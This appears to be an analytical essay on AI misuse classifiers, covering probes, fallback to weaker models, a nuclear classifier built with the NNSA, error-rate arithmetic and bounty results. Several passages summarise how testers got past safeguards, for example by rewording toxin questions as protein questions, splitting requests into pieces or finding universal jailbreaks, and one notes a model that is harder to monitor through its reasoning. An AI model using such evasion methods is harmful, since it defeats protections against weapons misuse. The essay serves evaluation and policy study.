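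A human reviewer can read a model's written reasoning, whereas a probe of its activations produces only a number. But a model may not write down everything that affects what it does. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning under some adversarial conditions, even though it behaves better overall than its predecessor. Activations are probably harder for an attacker to manipulate, as Anthropic argues, but they are much harder to explain to a user who wants to appeal.

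Google has tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they need far less computing power than a second language model, but that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. This is a serious weakness in cybersecurity, where a user may upload a whole program or leave an agent working for hours.

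*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI, another developer, trained to keep a summary of the conversation and update it at every token. Reflection AI also labelled each part of a conversation separately, so the score should rise while a user asks for malware and fall while the model refuses. In tests with 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6 per cent, although it ran on its own extra processor.

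To label the training data, a language model worked through a fixed series of policy questions about each part. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches. If they led to different conclusions, Alfano and colleagues left that part unlabelled. This keeps doubtful labels out of the probe's training data, but the probe also gets no direct training on cases that the policy itself leaves unclear.

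### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to flagged content is to refuse before the model writes anything, but the system can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

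Anthropic charges users for some refusals, including those in biology, even when the model has produced no output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, because the charges make it expensive to test what the filter blocks with thousands of prompts. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the same classifier also pays, although the company says it charges only in the categories where false positives are rarest.

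#### Fallback to a weaker model

With fallback, the system passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology and chemistry questions sent to the Fable models, and Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but companies that use the API have to set it up themselves. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

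Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, since a student with an innocent question still gets a decent answer. It also limits what an attacker can gain. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test, so the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

The weaker model may have looser rules. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions put directly to Opus 5 don't fall back, because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in biology.

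Export law applies equally to weaker models. If Opus 4.8 gave a foreign user controlled information after a fallback, that would be an export, just as it would be if Fable had written the answer. Fallback therefore suits a developer that wants to limit the most advanced help, but it doesn't satisfy a rule that forbids sharing particular information.

#### Review and partial answers

A flag can also lead to a later investigation. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it could look more closely at users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. Such investigations require records, and SC Media reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used Fable 5 or comparable models. Reviewing several requests together may reveal a purpose that no single request does, but some customers have good reasons not to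 want their data kept.

Developers can also train the model itself to give safer answers. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 system card that choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not be. It therefore trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which help as much as is safe. Nuclear law makes a similar distinction between general descriptions and the details of critical steps, but here the model has to judge where the details begin. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer requests needlessly.

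### A constitution and a control list

A legal control list can set an exact limit, such as covering chips that run at 400 MHz or above. A constitution could contain the same limit, but the classifier would learn it from examples and might treat 390 MHz and 410 MHz alike. The classifier is better at distinctions that are hard to put into numbers, such as the difference between explaining how a poison works and explaining how to produce it.

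Anthropic has published a detailed account of the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block or allow. It puts them in four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw);
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems;
- benign uses, such as fixing known flaws.

Some of these rules depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, so a request can become acceptable once a competitor widely releases a model that can find the same flaws.

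Anthropic also acknowledges in its published rules that text is limited evidence. It says legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation, so it blocks the whole category for general users. For Fable 5.1, the company uses the form of the code as a rough substitute for some of the missing facts. The model may look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. This restriction also applies to defenders who have only the compiled program.

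Government agencies write control lists, often following international agreements, and courts can review the agencies' actions. A developer writes its own constitution. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments but made the final decision itself. A company can therefore use biologists' knowledge without waiting for an official process, but biologists have no formal way to object to the result.

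Export control lists are public, but not all constitutions are. Anthropic published its early chemical rules and listed its cyber categories, but it announced its new biology rules without publishing them. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for security reasons. Scientists need to know what the filter forbids, but publishing the rules in full could show attackers exactly where it stops.

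A classifier's constitution can change much faster than a regulation. Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier over several weeks. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cyber classifier, Anthropic trained a new one in about two weeks. By contrast, the abandoned export category for model weights stayed in the regulations for about 18 months. But the new cyber classifier also interrupted ordinary programming more often, and users had no chance to comment first.

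### Facts that are not in the text

Suppose a law controlled a factory's mustard recipe the way export law controls technology. The factory could share the recipe with American citizens but would need a licence to share it with foreigners. The control would end once somebody lawfully published the recipe.

Suppose a chatbot tells two people in Ohio, one American and one French, to soak the seeds in cold vinegar overnight and then grind them. Because the questions and answers are identical, a classifier gives both exchanges the same score, even though only the answer to the French person needs a licence. If the factory prints the recipe in a cookbook the next day, the chatbot can lawfully give both people the same answer without a licence.

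Better training can't help a classifier tell a lawful exchange from an unlawful one when their text is identical. A probe can't either, because it reads activations that the model computes from that same text. A developer could give the classifier the missing facts, but they would have to come from an identity check and a library.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order required Anthropic to limit access by nationality to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

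## A nuclear classifier built with the US government

A developer that screens for nuclear weapons information may not be allowed to know which information is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, and the department's laboratories. Of the publicly known projects, this one has come closest to using the government's secret knowledge to screen conversations with an AI model.

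### What each side could not share

NNSA staff know what makes a nuclear question dangerous, but much of what they know is Restricted Data, which they can't share with people who lack clearances. Anthropic had many real conversations to test a filter on, but it had to protect its users' data and couldn't simply give their chats to a national security agency. Anthropic describes working within these limits on sharing information as the most challenging part of the project, harder than the technical work.

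Neither Anthropic nor the government could easily have built the classifier alone. A list of suspicious topics that Anthropic compiled from textbooks could have omitted a detail that looks minor but matters a great deal to a weapon designer, and nobody at the company would have noticed. Government officials could have described that detail exactly, but they had much less experience with what people ask chatbots.

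The ban on confirming published claims also kept the NNSA from simply going through a pile of model answers and marking the correct ones.

### How they built it

The work began in April 2024 with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for about a year. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

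The NNSA then used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they turned it into a classifier that could score conversations in real time.

Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which it generated to imitate what users might type, so that it wouldn't need to use anyone's private chats. It based the prompts on examples from the NNSA and made some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. Finally, it deployed the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic.

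The method avoids confirming secrets because the experts judged whether a conversation was worrying without having to say whether any claim in it was true. As a result, the classifier doesn't apply the legal definition of Restricted Data. It could find several indicators in a conversation that contains nothing classified, or find none in an innocent-looking engineering question that includes a classified number. The exact boundary is still in the government's classification guides, and Anthropic has an approximation that officials were willing to share.

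### What 96 per cent accuracy means

Anthropic's announcement reports that the classifier distinguished concerning conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing. According to the company's technical post, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones, and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction explaining that the remaining 5.2 per cent were harmful conversations labelled harmless, rather than the reverse.

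These percentages also reveal the make-up of the test. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic hasn't published the exact counts, but a test of 316 prompts would produce the same percentages if it came out like this:

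| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The overall accuracy figure depends heavily on this mix. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, unchanged, would have scored 97.4 per cent on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included only about 85 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts would flag none of the 85 about 43 per cent of the time, and one that wrongly flags 3.5 per cent would flag none about 5 per cent of the time. The test is therefore too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a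 small error rate would affect many people.

The miss rate is a little better established. With 12 misses out of 231, the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between about 3 and 9 per cent. The test does show that Anthropic got useful information from the NNSA's indicators, since a classifier built from them mostly agreed with the experts.

But real users may not write prompts of this kind. Anthropic says its synthetic data contained clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while someone who wants to build a weapon has good reason to make their requests unclear. The published results include no separate score for disguised requests or jailbreaks. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of testing, and it doesn't specify in its technical post whether the final score came from prompts it had kept out of the earlier rounds. If not, the score probably somewhat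 overstates how well the classifier handles new prompts.

### What happened with real users

When the classifier ran on real traffic, events in the Middle East had made nuclear weapons a common topic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second step, which it calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A question about enrichment that looks odd on its own seems much more likely to be about the news when it is one of several similar questions asked in the same week as a military strike.

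The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work and didn't know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody wrote these prompts with the classifier in mind. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were or how many got through.

Anthropic concludes that the classifier performed well in deployment, but it has published no error rates for real traffic, and some would be hard to obtain. Its staff can read a flagged conversation and decide that it was harmless. To find dangerous conversations that the classifier missed, someone able to recognise them would have to search the unflagged ones. The NNSA's experts are best able to do this, but the privacy constraint that led Anthropic to use synthetic prompts also keeps them from seeing real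 ones. They therefore checked the classifier on synthetic conversations, and Anthropic judged the real ones largely by itself.

Anthropic described the classifier in 2025 as an experimental addition to its monitoring. Monitoring part of the traffic works better against persistent users than against single questions. If the classifier screened a random tenth of all conversations, it would have a 10 per cent chance of seeing a single dangerous conversation, but an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 20 such conversations held by the same person. By then the model might already have answered that person's most important question. Complying with a law that forbids communicating certain information requires something closer to the blocking classifiers that Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons.

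### Does the model have any secrets to reveal?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the project is misconceived. The institute summarises her view as being that Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon is a magic trick and security theatre. The argument is that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

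The usual reply is that a model can work out or assemble something dangerous from public material, much as Howard Morland and John Aristotle Phillips did in the 1970s. Zhang and Henderson also raise the possibility of AI systems that do scientific research on their own and reconstruct nuclear secrets with software tools.

Khlaaf is right that a model can't repeat a classified measurement that appears nowhere in its training data. Her argument is weaker for knowledge that a good physicist could derive, and it weakens further as models get better at physics. It also depends on the training data containing no secrets, which a developer can't easily verify because the web pages it collects may include leaked Restricted Data.

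Future models may also be given secrets on purpose. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises proposals to use generative AI in licensing nuclear plants and in weapons work, because regulators and laboratories could have to hand over sensitive data. A model trained on such data would retain some of it, and the report argues that people can always get around a model's guardrails. On this view, a classifier can't adequately protect secrets that a model has learned, and a model that has learned none doesn't need one, so the sensible policy is to keep secrets out of models. That is good advice, but it doesn't address sensitive information that a model can derive without being given it.

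The public evidence doesn't show whether Claude ever produced anything that worried the NNSA. The agency spent a year questioning the models and then helped build a safeguard, which suggests that it took the possibility seriously. But neither the agency nor Anthropic has published what the testers found, so the charge of security theatre is hard to prove or refute.

It is also unclear whether information is the right thing to control. In workshops in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, consulted experts on the security of civilian nuclear sites. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, rather than dangerous knowledge. It may therefore make more sense to concentrate on protecting the material and the facilities.

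The experts were still concerned about a different kind of synthesis, in which a model could combine public facts about a facility's layout, operations and suppliers to find a weakness in its security. A classifier trained to detect weapons development might well fail to flag a series of questions about delivery schedules and fences, even though stolen material could help a bomb-maker more than a design would.

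### Trusting officials nobody can see

Anthropic's staff could check that the classifier agreed with the NNSA's labels, but they had little means of checking whether the labels were right. Outsiders know even less, because neither the company nor the agency has published the indicators. If the indicators are too broad, the classifier could flag a graduate student's legitimate research, and the student would have no way to challenge the officials' judgment. When the government objected to Morland's article in 1979, *The Progressive* at least knew which article was in dispute and could bring its own experts to court.

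Officials have some reason to be overcautious, because people may blame them if a dangerous answer gets through but are unlikely to hear about a student who gave up on a question. But keeping the indicators private makes them harder for attackers to avoid. Nuclear secrecy has always required outsiders to trust those inside the system, and the classifier extends this arrangement to ordinary conversations, most of which have nothing to do with weapons.

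Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, along with guidance on how to test for them. They think private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies, but that smaller developers will need a proper process as their models improve. They note that the government doesn't have to rely on cooperation, since the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

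Cooperation also depends on politics. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, not over the classifier. But an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the military's own blacklisting of the company, although Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as divided.

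An order to stop using Claude doesn't obviously prevent Anthropic from running a classifier it already has. But keeping the classifier up to date requires people with access to the secrets, because only they can tell whether the indicators still cover what newer models can work out. It is unclear whether the NNSA still helps with this.

### Have other developers adopted it?

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but repeating the whole process also requires the NNSA's time and a secure place to test models.

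There is little public sign that anyone has done so. The Forum's January 2026 update mentions classifiers only as one of several safeguards developers could apply. It links to Anthropic's work but names no other company that has adopted the method. The Forum's workshops also avoided the problem the NNSA classifier was meant to solve. Participants found it hard to make progress on weapons development without classified information, so they concentrated on the security of nuclear sites and materials.

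Other companies may have adopted something similar without announcing it. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that the group releases material on this subject only after expert review, because publishing it could help or attract malicious actors.

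## How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic's test of its nuclear classifier used too few prompts to establish a low error rate. The company has published much more about the mistakes of its chemical and biological classifiers, including results from real conversations and from thousands of hours of attacks by paid testers. These systems blocked between 0.036 and 44 per cent of content. The range is wide partly because the systems differ, and partly because the figures depend heavily on who is asking and what the developer counts as a mistake.

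### Moving the threshold

A developer can eliminate either kind of error by accepting enough of the other. A classifier with a threshold of zero misses nothing because it flags every exchange. If the threshold is above the highest possible score, the classifier never flags an innocent user, but it never flags an attacker either. The table uses invented numbers to show the errors at thresholds between these extremes, for 1,000 permitted chemistry questions and 20 restricted ones.

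| Threshold | Permitted questions flagged | Restricted questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 120 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches five more restricted questions and blocks 25 more permitted ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only the last two restricted questions and blocks another 90 permitted ones. The number of permitted questions blocked for each restricted one caught usually rises as the threshold falls, because the lowest-scoring restricted questions look most like ordinary chemistry.

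The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability, p, that an exchange is restricted. If M is the harm done by a miss and F is the harm done by a false positive, letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is therefore better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

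A developer that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false positive should block anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent probability of being harmful. Nearly everything it blocks close to that threshold will be harmless, but blocking it is still right by the developer's own standards. Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing makes a false positive less bad, which justifies blocking even more. In practice, a classifier's scores are seldom accurate probabilities, and nobody can put a reliable number on how bad a miss would be for a biological weapon. This calculation explains why developers block so much harmless content, but they can't use it to set an exact threshold.

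A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold can't do. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave their first testers refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, because they had prioritised resistance to jailbreaks over everything else. An improved version for the same subjects refused about 1.74 per cent and stopped more of the attacks in a sample recorded from the testers. The comparison on attacks probably favours the improved version slightly, because the testers had aimed those attacks at the prototype and couldn't adapt them.

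### Blocking harmless content on purpose

The safety margin follows from the same reasoning. In a diagram published in August 2026, Anthropic arranges biology content from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with two bands in between, dual-use research and the safety margin, which contains requests that are very likely benign. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked both bands, and its August replacement lets more of the margin through.

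Error rates depend on whether a developer counts these deliberate blocks as mistakes. In August, Anthropic described very low-risk requests caught by the margin as false positives. In its September 1 system card for Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses the classifier isn't intended to block, and discussed the margin separately. Under the second definition, a company could widen its margin and report fewer false positives while its users got more refusals.

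Neither definition covers the case of a virologist whose legitimate question falls into the dual-use band. Under the rules, the classifier should block that question, so the developer counts the block as a success. But the virologist loses an answer she may be legally entitled to, and a court weighing a compulsory filter would probably take her view rather than the developer's.

### An average over everybody

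The best-known figure for false positives is a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, which Sharma and colleagues measured by running their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that this increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The true increase could therefore have been close to zero or noticeably larger.

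The same classifiers did much worse on chemistry. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 real chatbot queries about it from WildChat. The model itself refused 3.6 per cent of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent that the model would have answered. The researchers also used exam questions from MMLU, which tests general academic knowledge, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine.

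| What the 2025 chemical classifiers screened | Wrongly or additionally blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50 per cent |
| Real chatbot queries about chemistry | 3.4 per cent |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05 per cent |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the poor result on GPQA to the classifier's limited grasp of chemistry. A question about an advanced synthesis shares much of its vocabulary with a question about making a nerve agent, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the field. In their tests, larger classifiers with the same resistance to attacks generally had lower false positive rates on difficult questions. This suggests that better classifiers will wrongly flag fewer experts' questions, although no classifier can identify who is asking from the text alone.

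An average over all users hides the burden on specialists because they are so few. If one in every 100 conversations resembled a GPQA chemistry question and the classifiers blocked 26.05 per cent of these, those conversations alone would add 0.26 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Nearly everyone else would hardly notice the filter, because more than two thirds of the 0.38-point increase would fall on 1 per cent of the traffic.

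A rate of 26 per cent makes a model close to unusable for specialists in the blocked subject. If each question has the same independent chance of being blocked, a chemist who asks ten has about a 5 per cent chance of getting ten answers. This estimate is rough, because real laboratory questions may be easier or harder to classify than exam questions. But a company that reports only its overall refusal rate has not shown that its filter is accurate in the subjects where accuracy matters most. That overall rate would also not show how often the filter blocks a researcher who brings a free-speech lawsuit.

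In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported a much lower figure. Their system, which combines a probe with a second classifier, flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored live traffic without acting on the results.

Most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 seems to have come from training and the choice of threshold rather than from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old arrangement of separate input and output classifiers, it refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The figures of 0.38 and 0.05 also measure slightly different things, since the first is an increase over the model's own refusals and the second is the share of traffic that the system flagged.

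Cunningham and colleagues don't break down the 0.05 per cent by subject. Since their probe tended to flag harmless scientific questions, scientists probably still get more than their share of the refusals, but it is unclear how much more.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong almost every time it flags something if the base rate, the share of traffic that is restricted, is low enough. Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges and one in a million is restricted, although nobody knows the real base rate. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95 per cent of restricted exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of permitted ones.

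| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted exchanges | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted exchanges | about 50,000 | about 99,950,000 | 99,999,900 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 95 out of about 50,095, or roughly 0.2 per cent. The general formula is:

precision = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

In this formula, d is the detection rate, r is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. The value of f in the example is the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged. They did not check which of those flags were mistakes, so the true false positive rate may be a little lower.

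Catching more of the restricted exchanges barely improves precision. A classifier with perfect detection would have 100 correct flags instead of 95, and its precision would still be about 0.2 per cent. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, more than 500 times lower than in the example. Precision also depends on the base rate, and would rise to about 16 per cent with the same classifier if one exchange in 10,000 were restricted.

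A classifier with a precision of 0.2 per cent can still be useful. A flag raises the chance that an exchange is restricted from one in a million to about one in 527, which is a good reason to switch to a weaker model or look more closely. But about 526 of every 527 flagged exchanges are harmless, so a flag is a bad reason to accuse anyone. At five minutes each, checking all the flagged exchanges would take a reviewer more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

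#### The same sum for biology

If the detection and false positive rates stay the same, precision is higher for a group in which restricted requests are more common. Suppose that 2 million of the 100 million exchanges are about biology and that these include all 100 restricted ones. The base rate within biology is then one in 20,000, and the classifier would produce 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 8.7 per cent.

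But the false positive rate would almost certainly change. A classifier for biological weapons is unlikely to flag a poem or a tax question, so most of its 50,000 false flags would already come from biology exchanges. If all of them did, the false positive rate among those exchanges would be 2.5 per cent, and precision would be back at 0.2 per cent. The 2.5 per cent figure is close to the 3.4 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured for chemistry queries. Screening only biology exchanges would save computing power, but it wouldn't make the flags more reliable.

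Requests from verified vaccine researchers are presumably much less likely to be dangerous than those from anonymous biology users, but much more likely to look dangerous. A filter tuned for the public would therefore be least accurate for these researchers, who most need the model's help.

### What paid attackers found

Developers measure misses mainly by paying people to try to get past the classifiers. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Each tester tried to find one method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000.

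A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a version of Claude without safeguards and giving credit for each important point they shared. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports testers submitted passed on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester's reports combined passed on six.

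The scores were an imperfect measure of how much useful information testers could extract, and could be too high or too low. Some testers scored highly by extracting very long answers that mentioned many of the right points amid a lot of padding. Others reworded a question about a toxin until it seemed to concern an ordinary protein. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. But testers got paid as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to seek more.

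The prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate also made it much harder to attack than a system people would want to use. In a public demonstration in February 2025, attackers instead targeted a Claude model whose classifiers covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a domain.

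The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody making a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them when it saw an attack working.

#### Comparing four designs

Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar programmes for the four designs they compared, with eight questions instead of ten and top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. They counted a serious failure whenever one attack drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions. They excluded participants who rarely triggered the classifiers, since they might have been using the free access for something else.

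| Design | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding one. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and took 100 hours to find. The cascade's serious failures took an average of 33 hours each to find. The final system had one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. It took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

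The final system has the lowest observed failure rate, but the evidence that it is better than the cascade is weak. If both systems had the same true failure rate, there would be about a 48 per cent chance of testers finding at most one failure in 198,000 queries. At the separate classifiers' failure rate, the chance of that result would still be about 12 per cent. The testers also faced different models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed half of the questions and some of the rewards between programmes.

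In the bounty programme, no single attack on the cascade produced answers to all the questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. Yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore shows only that the entrants could not find one in the time they were willing to spend. A state weapons programme could employ more skilled people and give them more time.

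#### How much a miss gives away

Attackers often get worse answers than honest users would. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA questions under two attacks that break a request into pieces and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and to 32.3 per cent under the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could devise a third that reduces accuracy less.

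Sharma and colleagues also worked out what partial answers might mean for a long project. In their simple model, a weapon takes 50 steps and a novice must complete every one. With detailed help, the novice has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, and with half the detail, a 50 per cent chance. Using their best tester's results, they assume that an attacker gets detailed help 60 per cent of the time and half the detail the rest of the time. The chance of success per step is then:

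0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the novice's chance of success would be 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 per cent, with an unguarded model and 0.77<sup>50</sup>, or about two in a million, with a guarded one. This calculation treats each step as a single independent attempt, but a novice who fails can ask again, as Sharma and colleagues recognise, and most real projects have a few difficult steps rather than 50 equal ones. Small gaps in a filter do matter less for a long process than for a short one, but the calculated size of the reduction is unreliable.

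All these tests reflect the developer's concern about whole weapons projects, not what the law forbids. Cunningham and colleagues don't count a jailbreak as a serious failure if it extracts one complete answer but fails on seven other questions. Under the export rules, that one answer could be an unauthorised export. A system with an excellent red-teaming record might therefore still regularly produce outputs that break the law.

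The output classifier can also act too late. In one automated test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues cut off each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the part a user would already have seen was harmful.

### Misses in real use

A red-teaming failure rate is the number of serious flaws found per thousand deliberate attempts to find them. It does not measure the share of restricted requests that get through in ordinary use, which no developer can measure directly. As with the nuclear classifier, counting misses means finding restricted exchanges among those the classifier passed, and if staff had a reliable way to do that, they would already have built it into the classifier.

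Random sampling is unlikely to find misses this rare. In the base-rate example, five restricted exchanges get through among 100 million. A team that read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have about a one in 2,000 chance of seeing any of the five. It would have to read about 13 million for an even chance of seeing one. The readers would also need enough expertise to recognise a restricted answer, which the attacker may have disguised.

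Developers are more likely to find misses if they search among scores just below the threshold or in other conversations held by people who have set off the classifier before. But the number they find is only a minimum, because an attacker whose first disguised request succeeds may never trigger a flag and has no reason to report the flaw. If a year passes without a known miss, the filter may be working well, there may have been no serious attackers, or attackers may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

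### How Claude Fable 5 lost most of biology and got some of it back

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how a very wide safety margin affects users. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company blocked more because well-resourced groups might want help with highly risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, models of this class could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models could. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

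Users therefore got answers to most biology and chemistry questions from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but estimated that this would delay everyone's access by weeks or months. Biologists could still use the older model, so the broad filter mainly denied them an improvement. This defence is reasonable for a temporary measure but gets weaker the longer the measure lasts.

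Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can include many exchanges and because Fable 5 also had classifiers for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Even at 0.05 per cent per exchange, a session of 50 exchanges would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one flag.

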